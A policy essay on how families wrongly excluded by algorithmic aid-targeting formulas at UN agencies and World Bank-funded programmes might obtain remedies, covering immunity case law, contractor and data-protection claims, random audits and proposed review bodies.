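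- If the state had a choice about what to do, it is responsible in the ordinary way.
- If it had no choice, the Court presumes that it respected human rights, provided that the organization protects those rights about as well as the European Convention does.
- The claimant can overturn that presumption by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case.

Ireland won because Community law offered comparable protection.

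*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned a man whom a UN committee had listed as a former head of finance of the Iraqi secret services. A Security Council resolution required states to freeze such people's assets and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. When he objected, the Swiss courts checked only that he was on the list and owned the assets.

The Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated his right to a court. The resolution did not expressly rule out judicial review, so the Swiss judges should have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary. The Court did not need the *Bosphorus* test to reach this result. According to the judgment, as reproduced on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, national courts must be able to obtain "sufficiently precise information" about a listing, in confidence if necessary. If they cannot, that is a strong sign that the measure is arbitrary.

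This reasoning would also apply to a case about the UN's goTravel software. A European government that used the program to stop a passenger could not reasonably blame the Security Council, which requires states to collect passenger data but does not tell them to stop that person. If the government could not explain the software's result to its own judges, the judges should count that against the government. The passenger might have to rely on the right to private life, because the Court does not apply the right to a fair hearing to decisions about admitting foreigners.

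None of this helps much when no state carried out the decision. In 2007 the Court rejected complaints about the UN mission in Kosovo because it attributed the mission's acts to the UN. It also normally rejects complaints about an organization's internal decisions if no state took part, unless the organization's procedures have a structural deficiency. A family refused aid could argue that having no appeal is the worst such deficiency. But the Court has examined such claims mainly in disputes about jobs, patents and business. In 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity even though the Srebrenica families had no other remedy against the organization.

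### Donors and host states

A donor that funds an aid programme, or even requires the agency to choose families by formula, would probably not be liable under the Dutch test, because funding and general instructions do not amount to effective control. The claim would be stronger if the donor's officials had told the agency to remove a particular group of families from the programme. The claimant would still have to show that the removal was unlawful, which is harder when she has lost a benefit than when she has lost a relative.

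A state that supplied the formula would be responsible for its own work, so effective control would not matter. If its statisticians had entered a weight with the wrong sign, a judge would ask whether they had been careless and whether they owed any duty to families they had never met. The place of the harm can also matter. For example, the American law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad.

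The 2011 draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations also cover states that knowingly help an organization break international law, which would not include an honest coding mistake. Klabbers (2022) notes in *Responsibility as Opportunism* that only states and organizations can invoke the articles, which leaves out the individuals who most need protection. He also doubts that rules on attribution can settle who caused the harm when a state and an organization act together, since the harm might not have happened without both.

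A host state that supplies incorrect data may have a duty to help remedy the harm. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee considered the case of two Belgians whom the Security Council had put on its sanctions list using information from Belgium. Belgium could not remove them itself, but the Committee said that it had to compensate them and do everything it could to get them removed. Their names came off the list in July 2009.

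Kenya is in a similar position if an error in its social registry puts a refugee in the wrong category for food aid. Its constitution gives everyone a right to fair administrative action, so a Kenyan judge could order officials to correct the registry. By the Committee's reasoning, Kenya should then press WFP and UNHCR to reconsider the refugee's category, though the agencies could still refuse.

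### Governments that run a bank-financed system

The woman in Akkar has a more direct route, because a Lebanese authority refused her the benefit. She could ask Lebanon's administrative court, the State Council, to annul that decision. She would have to show that the refusal broke Lebanese law, for example because the authority had used incorrect data or ignored its own criteria. She would not have to prove anything against the World Bank. The authority should not be able to use the loan conditions as an excuse, since the government chose to borrow the money.

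A national court can sometimes correct a whole system. A Dutch ruling ended the SyRI program for everyone, and Australians recovered money through a class action over Robodebt. But both countries had well-resourced courts, and lawyers or campaign groups willing to bring the cases.

The woman in Akkar may be too late to bring a challenge, because administrative courts often allow only weeks or months and the authority refused her long ago. A lawyer could also cost more than the benefit is worth. She would then need the formula, which a government may refuse to disclose, as Jordan's aid fund did when Human Rights Watch asked for its weights. The Bank may have a copy, but its archives are inviolable. Even if she won, the judge might only order the authority to decide again, and it could refuse her again for lack of funds.

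### Contractors and the UN's contract terms

The 1946 Convention gives immunity to the UN, its officials and experts on missions for it, but does not mention contractors. A company that builds or runs software for the UN therefore normally has to defend itself in court like any other business.

Some of the UN's immunity can still help a supplier. The Convention protects UN property "by whomsoever held" and makes UN documents inviolable wherever they are. A supplier with household scores on its servers could say that the files belong to the UN and that it is not allowed to release them. It could also argue that it only followed the UN's instructions. American courts sometimes protect contractors who followed the federal government's instructions, and a supplier might ask them to extend this protection to work for the UN.

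Under the UN's General Conditions of Contract, its standard terms for suppliers, the contractor is an independent business and not the UN's agent. If outsiders sue the UN over something the contractor did, the contractor must defend the UN and cover its losses. Disputes between the UN and the contractor go to arbitration, and nothing in the contract waives the UN's immunity. Individual agreements and those of separate agencies can have different terms.

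These terms protect the UN from the cost of a supplier's mistakes, but give a refugee no claim of her own. Because she did not sign the contract, she cannot use its arbitration clause, but the clause should not stop her from suing the supplier in court either.

There she would have to show that the supplier owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss. If it had reversed the weight for having a disabled child, she could at least identify the mistake. The widow in Tripoli would have a much weaker claim, because a supplier that correctly processed her outdated family record did nothing wrong. Both claims would also be harder to win because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

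### Whether data protection law reaches the company

The GDPR imposes duties on both controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. On its face, the regulation therefore covers a Dutch company that hosts refugee records for WFP.

The UN disagrees. Veber recounts that it asked the EU to exempt such companies, complaining of the regulation's "adverse impact" on its work. The best argument for an exemption is that a regulator who could order a company to open or delete the UN's files would indirectly control the UN.

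The European Data Protection Board disagrees, saying that companies covered by the GDPR must still comply with it when they exchange data with immune organizations. Its position is more convincing on a company's own duties, such as keeping files secure. Those duties matter because cyberattacks on humanitarian organizations have exposed the personal data of about 500,000 people. A company can meet these duties without stopping the UN from deciding how to use its data.

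But the GDPR would do little for someone with a wrong score. The controller has to answer requests to see or correct data, while the processor only has to help. A company that received such a request from the widow would probably refer her to WFP. She might win compensation if the company's poor security had exposed her file, but she would not get a new decision.

### Palantir and the iris scanners

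In February 2019 WFP announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company known for its work with police and surveillance agencies, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. WFP said that making its data easier to use would improve its supply chain, cash transfers and nutrition work. Critics warned in Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP* (2019) that the deal could seriously undermine the rights of the people WFP serves.

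Seven years later, Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes Palantir's work as data management, operational planning and optimization. The data includes information about aid recipients "in aggregate form", meaning totals rather than individual files. These accounts do not show that Palantir's software decides which families receive aid. A family that wanted to sue the company would first have to find out whether the software had affected its case. Privacy International has criticized the partnership since it began, but its recent comment does not mention any lawsuit.

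Biometric payments affect individuals more directly. WFP and UNHCR introduced iris scans in a refugee camp in Jordan, where 76,000 Syrians could buy food by looking into a scanner at the supermarket. The company IrisGuard supplied the technology, which checks the shopper against records held by UNHCR and a bank within seconds.

If the scanner failed to recognize a refugee and she could not buy food, she would not know whether the fault lay with the camera, UNHCR's record, the bank or the connection between them. Only the UN agencies are immune, so a court could in principle hear a claim against IrisGuard or the bank. Each company could blame the other or the agencies, and the logs that would show what failed might belong to the UN. It is unclear whether any refugee has brought such a claim.

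### What a successful claim can bring

| Defendant | What the claimant must show | What she could win |
|---|---|---|
| State that took part in an organization's act | It controlled the specific act, and the act was unlawful | Money, and perhaps an apology |
| European state that carried out an organization's decision | The state's own measure violated her rights | Money, and pressure for a proper review of that measure |
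| Government running a bank-financed system | The refusal or the system broke national law | A new decision, sometimes for everyone affected |
| Contractor or software supplier | Its carelessness caused her loss | Money, and documents that do not belong to the UN |
| Company covered by the GDPR | It broke its own duties as a processor | Money, or an order to the company |

Only a claim against the government running the system is likely to get the decision corrected. For a family refused aid by WFP, the most useful result of a lawsuit might be access to a supplier's test report, which could show that the formula misjudges households like theirs. A donor that had paid compensation would also have good reason to require an appeal process as a condition of its next grant, but WFP would still decide who received the cash.

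## Designing a remedy that does not depend on courts

A remedy without courts has to change what the agencies do, and the order of its steps matters. The widow in Tripoli can't dispute a calculation she doesn't know about, and even a favourable ruling won't help her this winter if no places are left.

### Notice and reasons

She first needs a message saying that a formula ranked her household, which facts it used and how to object. A Canadian directive that has applied to new federal systems since 2020 requires departments to tell people when a program makes or helps make an administrative decision about them, to explain the decision afterwards and to publish an assessment of the system's likely impact. Compliance looks patchy. Researchers who compiled a register in 2024 found about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, but only a small fraction had a published assessment, partly because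 the directive does not cover every use. For an agency that already texts families about their aid, a fuller message would cost very little.

The agencies' fear that families will game the formula would be justified if the agencies gave out exact scores, because families could then work out a formula that adds up weighted facts. The invented formula earlier has three unknown numbers: a constant, a weight for household size and a weight for the share of working-age men. Three families in different enough circumstances could compare their files and scores, write three equations and solve them. A formula with a constant and 40 weights would take 41 families.

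Exact scores should therefore go only to a reviewer. The widow only needs to know whether removing her brother-in-law would put her below the cut-off. The agency should tell her only after verifying that he left, so that nobody can test one false change after another.

### Rechecking the decision

If a woman's file still counts a man who has left her household, an employee should be able to correct it in days, not months, by checking that he has gone and rerunning the same formula. Jordan's aid fund can already correct a record and rank the household again.

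Internal checks miss many errors, however. In Britain, people refused the main disability benefit must ask the government department to reconsider before they can appeal to a tribunal. For years, tribunals have overturned well over half of the decisions that reach a hearing, even though the department had already looked at each one twice. The people who persist probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so the department's overall error rate is likely lower. But these reversals are still a good reason to let someone outside the agency review the cases it refuses to change.

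That reviewer has to be able to examine the algorithm as well as the person's case file. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using. Six failed its basic requirements, for reasons including poor checks for bias and weak security. The Court of Audit could not order anyone to fix them, but it was able to inspect the systems, which the judges in the SyRI case could not do.

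The reviewer should also be able to start work without a complaint. *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, a paper by the Washington advocacy group Bank Information Center, notes that the World Bank Group's CAO can open an investigation when people are too afraid of reprisals to complain. Refugees who depend on an agency for food may well have that fear. The paper also notes that the Inspection Panel accepts complaints about a project before the board approves it, when the project is still easy to change. A reviewer of algorithms could likewise test a formula before an agency uses it to rank anyone.

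### Stopping a faulty system

The best precedent for a power to suspend is ITER, an international organization building an experimental nuclear fusion reactor in southern France. ITER has immunity, but article 14 of its 2006 founding agreement requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, public and occupational health, and the environment. In January 2022 the French nuclear safety regulator refused to let ITER begin an irreversible stage of assembly until it had answered questions about matters such as radiation protection. ITER has since changed how it plans to prove that the reactor is safe. The halt added to the project's delays, though defective components caused much of the delay.

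In an aid programme, the reviewer should be able to block only new cuts, and only for a limited time. If 300 families were about to lose $75 a month under a suspect formula, a two-month pause would cost $45,000. Because someone has to fund the pause, a reviewer should use the power only when there is good evidence of a fault that affects many people.

### An audit of 400 households

Complaints reveal only some mistakes. The UN human rights office's *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022) found that as little as 1 to 3% of a development bank's projects may come before its complaints body.

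In the invented programme described earlier, the agency ranks 10,000 households and selects 3,000. Of the 7,000 it leaves out, 1,900 are poor, but the agency does not know this. Auditors could estimate the number by drawing 400 of the 7,000 at random and interviewing them about their spending. They would expect to find about 109 poor households, or 27%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 400) × √((7,000 − 400) / 6,999) ≈ 0.042

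The first square root measures how much the result varies by chance from sample to sample. The second corrects this slightly because the auditors visit a noticeable part of the whole group. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough to capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 such audits. The auditors could therefore report that between 23% and 31% of the excluded households are poor, or roughly 1,600 to 2,200 families.

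The auditors should also visit a sample of the selected households and count those that are not poor, to separate the formula's mistakes from the effect of the budget. In a sample of 200 from the 3,000 selected, about 60 would not be poor. That puts the share of misdirected places at 30%, give or take six percentage points, which is about 900 places, give or take 180.

At $25 a visit, the 600 interviews would cost $15,000. If the programme pays $75 a month for eight months, its cash budget is $1.8 million, so the audit would take less than 1% of it. The same money would support 25 families for the whole cycle, and those families could fairly object if the agency then ignored the results.

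**From the audit to group correction**

Suppose someone entered the weight for having a disabled child with the wrong sign, and this mistake accounts for 400 of the 900 misdirected places. Among the 7,000 excluded households, 500 have a disabled child, and 400 of those are poor. The auditors would sample about 29 households with a disabled child and find that 23 of them (about 80%) were poor. Of the other 371 households they sampled, about 86 (23%) would be poor. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap this wide.

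The auditors would then know where in the formula to look. Once the agency corrected the sign and reran the ranking, the 400 families would move above the cut-off, whether or not they had complained, joined the sample or heard of the audit. The rerun would also show which 400 households now fell below it. In the example none of them is poor, though in practice some would be.

Britain has corrected a much larger group of cases. Its pensions department had underpaid many married women, widows and people over 80, partly because its old computer systems relied on staff to spot what pensioners were owed. From 2021 the department searched its own records, and by 2025 it had found more than 100,000 underpayments, worth over £700 million. It had expected to spend about £24 million on staff for the first three years or so, a small sum compared with what people were owed. But some errors dated back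 to 1985, and many pensioners had died before the department found their underpayments.

An audit can still miss errors that affect small groups. If only 70 of the excluded households had a disabled child, the sample would contain about four of them, too few to draw conclusions from. Auditors should visit extra households from small groups that a formula might treat badly. Families may also understate their spending if they think the interview could bring them aid, so interviewers need to check food stocks and possessions as well as ask questions.

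The agency should not audit itself. The American food assistance programme SNAP requires states to review random samples of their cases, including those of households they have refused or cut off, and can charge states whose payment error rates stay high. In 2017 Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska together paid more than $16 million to settle allegations that they had skewed their reviews to report fewer errors. A donor that punished every error it learned of would encourage the same behaviour. It would do better to penalize agencies that skip audits or fail to correct the errors that audits find.

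### Keeping places in reserve

An agency that has committed its whole budget can't act on a successful appeal. If the invented programme filled 2,900 places at the start and held back 100, the reserve would be worth $60,000 over the cycle, just enough for the 95 families whose individual appeals succeeded in the earlier example. On a fixed date, perhaps two months into the cycle, the agency would give any unused places to the next families in the ranking, with back payments for the months they had waited.

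Waiting is still hard on people who need the money now. The agency could keep a smaller reserve if it also used places that open up when families move away, as many did in Lebanon in 2025.

Group correction needs money for a different purpose, which is to avoid cutting families off without warning. If the auditors report after two months, the agency could immediately move 400 places to the right families, but some of the families losing those places would be poor too. Paying both groups for two months would cost $60,000, which would use up the entire reserve. An agency that expects to find faults like this one should therefore have a separate fund for them.

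### Paying for past losses

The 400 families also went without cash for the first two months. Paying them what they missed would cost another $60,000 and would not require a hearing for each family. The UN has handled claims this way before. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission to compensate people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The commission received about 2.7 million claims. It paid fixed sums to people forced to leave, normally $2,500 per person or $5,000 per family, and checked many of their claims against travel records. By 2022 it had paid out $52.4 billion. That money came from Iraq's oil exports, however, and the UN has never paid compensation on that scale from its own funds.

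OHCHR compares several ways of setting money aside in development projects, and most of them could work for aid:

- A standing fund takes a fixed percentage of an organization's revenue. Someone has to decide who qualifies and whether they must prove fault.
- An escrow account holds money from the start of a project and releases it when a defined event occurs. Defining such events is hard when the harm is social.
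- Insurance spreads the cost, but the insurer may dispute liability, and the people harmed may have to prove their case before a court or arbitrator.
- A performance bond lets the project's owner claim money if a contractor fails to fix a problem. The World Bank tried this on construction contracts after a road project in Uganda led to serious abuse.

The study favors money that an organization sets aside in advance, because people can receive it while the bank and its client are still arguing over who should pay. Insurance would be a poor fit for an aid formula, since a family refused aid could rarely prove that the agency was legally liable.

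Some lenders fear that borrowers will take less care if the bank helps to pay for harm. OHCHR replies that projects already carry insurance against environmental damage, which creates the same risk. It is more concerned that lenders and borrowers can now leave the costs to the people they have harmed. It would have a bank contribute according to its part in the harm. A bank that knew of a serious risk and did nothing would provide money or other help, while one that had only financed the project would press the borrower to remedy the harm.

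An external review of IFC and MIGA recommended in 2020 that both clients and the two institutions set money aside for remedies. The weaker framework that IFC/MIGA (2025) adopted for a three-year trial describes any contribution as voluntary and not an admission of liability. In most cases, the institutions expect to offer "enabling activities" such as fact-finding, technical assistance and community projects. They say that paying for remedies directly would carry legal, financial and operational risks, and that they cannot act as insurers for their clients, whose businesses they do not run.

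That last point is reasonable for a lender, but it would not excuse WFP or UNHCR, which choose the families themselves. The framework does leave room for other kinds of help, and IFC says it is the first of its kind from a development finance institution. Its results are still unclear. IFC and MIGA missed a six-month deadline to define measures of success, according to Bank Information Center's *BIC proposes Key Performance Indicators*. The group suggests asking whether the harm has stopped, whether people have received anything that addresses it, whether the remedy has lasted and whether the institutions have changed their behaviour.

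Some families will also want the agency to admit what it did. Yamamoto argues that a meaningful apology must acknowledge the specific wrong, involve the people harmed and commit the organization to reform. A text message saying "we entered the weight for disability incorrectly, and we have corrected it" would meet much of that standard if the back payment also arrived.

### Publishing results and carrying them out

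The agency should publish its error rates, the faults it has found and the number of families it has paid, without naming anyone or revealing the weights. Managers may reasonably fear that donors will read "27% of refused families are poor" and take their money elsewhere, but the agency can publish the cause alongside the figure. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,900 poor families missed out because there were too few places, and supporting 1,000 more families for a cycle would cost $600,000. That information is more useful to donors than a claim that the targeting works well.

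Findings should also take effect by default. An agency could borrow the rule used for the sanctions Ombudsperson's recommendations, so that a finding takes effect after a fixed period unless the governing board overrules it. The board should have to give its reasons in public. Without such a rule, a finding of harm can leave people without a remedy. In Bolivia, the Inspection Panel linked harm from a road project to the World Bank's failure to follow its own policies, but people there say they have still received no redress, according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*.

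### Four possible institutions

**A standing claims commission** could hear all the claims from one programme or country. The UN's model peacekeeping agreement already provides for one, though the UN has never set one up. In the doctoral thesis *The third-party liability of international organisations*, Henquet (2022) points out that either side can block the commission under the current model by failing to appoint its member, because no outsider can make the appointment instead. Henquet would let the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers arbitrations, appoint the missing member.

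In an aid programme for refugees, an outside authority should fill the host state's seat. A government that wants refugees to leave has little reason to appoint someone who would add families to the aid list.

**Binding arbitration accepted in advance** is the core of Henquet's larger plan, which he calls a "complete remedy system". The General Assembly would create a single mechanism for private law claims against the UN, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration would run it. The two sides would first try to settle within a limited time, with a mediator if they wished. If they failed, one arbitrator would normally decide the case.

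Henquet borrows much of the procedure from proposals that the UN Secretary-General made for disputes with consultants. The arbitrator would usually decide on written documents, hold any hearing by video for no more than two days, and rule within a set period, such as 30 days. A standing appeals tribunal could review awards on limited grounds. It would also make the final decision on whether a claim is a private law claim, so the UN could no longer reject a case like Haiti's on its own authority.

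National courts can cancel an ordinary arbitration award made in their country. Henquet proposes to prevent this with a new treaty, modelled on the one that governs arbitration between foreign investors and states. Governments that joined would have to recognize the awards and keep their courts out of the proceedings, and the UN would keep its immunity.

The plan would help someone injured by a UN truck, or attacked after software caused their request for protection to be overlooked. It would help the widow less, because her claim might still fail the private law test and she would have to pay half of the arbitrator's fee, starting with a deposit. For a $600 claim, the organization should pay the whole fee.

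**A shared algorithm reviewer** would be a permanent office of statisticians, lawyers and investigators serving several organizations. It would hear disputes that an internal recheck had not settled, run the random audits and order group correction. No existing body does all of this for aid agencies, but INTERPOL's commission handles individual cases and checks whole systems. Henquet notes that 58 organizations already share the International Labour Organization's tribunal, and that the organization facing a complaint pays for the hearing.

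The Inspection Panel's budget of $5.36 million gives a rough idea of what a small office would cost, though audits would add to that. WFP alone received almost $10 billion in 2024. Its income has fallen sharply since, but even if it halved, $5 million would be 0.1% of it.

The office would need broad rules on who can complain. The Bank Information Center reports that the Inspection Panel declined to investigate a complaint about a census project in Ecuador. The group says the project had stripped Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people of social benefits. An office reviewing automated decisions would be of little use if it turned away cases like that.

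**A waiver for a defined class of claims** would let national courts hear only those claims. The European Space Agency's founding convention already lets outsiders sue for damage from road accidents caused by the agency's vehicles. Such claims are easy to define and insure, and they don't give judges control over the space programme. An aid agency could similarly accept lawsuits over leaked personal data or false accusations of fraud.

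Article 14 of the ITER agreement is a related provision, though it requires the organization to follow national safety law and does not give people a general right to sue. It is also the best answer to the fear that any outside control destroys an organization's independence, because French inspectors can stop unsafe work but cannot choose ITER's experiments or spend its budget. The comparison is limited because France has a strong regulator and wants the reactor to succeed, whereas a host government hostile to refugees might use the same power to obtain their files.

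| Form | Best suited to | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing claims commission | Many similar claims from one programme | The organization | Depends heavily on who appoints the members |
| Binding arbitration | Injuries and larger losses | Both sides, under Henquet's plan | Expensive for small claims; covers only private law disputes |
| Shared algorithm reviewer | Faults in records, scores and formulas | The participating organizations | No complete precedent |
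| Waiver for a class of claims | Narrow harms that an insurer will cover | The organization or its insurer | Courts in different countries may disagree |

For families refused aid, the shared reviewer is the best choice, because it could correct a formula for everyone without deciding whether each claim belongs to private law. Arbitration would be a useful addition for people who are seriously injured. A waiver could come later, for harms that agencies have learned to insure against.

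### Who could make organizations accept it

Governing boards have the most direct power to create a remedy. The General Assembly could adopt Henquet's mechanism by resolution, though states would have to join the treaty separately, and the boards of WFP and other agencies could create a shared reviewer by agreement. The World Bank's board has an opportunity now because the policy for its merged complaints body is still unwritten, and the World Bank Group (2026) has promised to consult outsiders on it. But boards can take powers back, as IFC's did in the Cambodian microfinance case, so the reviewer's founding rules should bar the board from removing a case once it has begun.

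Donors can move faster, because they can write notice, audits and a reserve into the next grant. They have done something similar before. The Bank Information Center gives members of the US Congress, notably Barney Frank, part of the credit for the Inspection Panel. But if each donor demanded its own audit, the agency would spend its time answering auditors. Donors should agree on one set of rules and pay for the work in addition to their aid, so that the families do not bear the cost.

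A host state has the most influence when an organization wants a new headquarters or a new agreement. Italy, which hosts WFP's headquarters, or Switzerland, which hosts UNHCR's, could ask for an independent reviewer in exchange for continued privileges. These governments would be safer partners than those of the countries where the agencies distribute aid, because the latter have more to gain from controlling the lists of aid recipients.

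Legislators could go further and make immunity conditional. Zunshine (2020), in *Improving International Organization Accountability*, takes his model from the 1998 settlement in which the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. The states then required companies outside the settlement to put money in escrow for future claims. Under his proposal, Congress would let international organizations keep their immunity under the 1945 American statute only if they paid into a relief account for every project they finance and accepted a binding claims tribunal.

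This would put real pressure on IFC, but Congress could not impose it on the UN or WFP without breaking the 1946 Convention. Zunshine accepts that the United States cannot force such a change on its own. He would also admit only very large claims, perhaps of at least $5 million, and only after claimants had tried the courts. At $600 per family, more than 8,300 refused families would be needed to reach that sum, and the 400 in the example would be owed only $240,000.

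Courts can apply similar pressure without new legislation. Henquet supports strong immunity but warns that lower courts in the Netherlands have fairly often refused it when claimants had no other way to seek a remedy. After *Georges* and *Mothers of Srebrenica*, the UN faces less risk of this, so boards and donors will probably have to act first.
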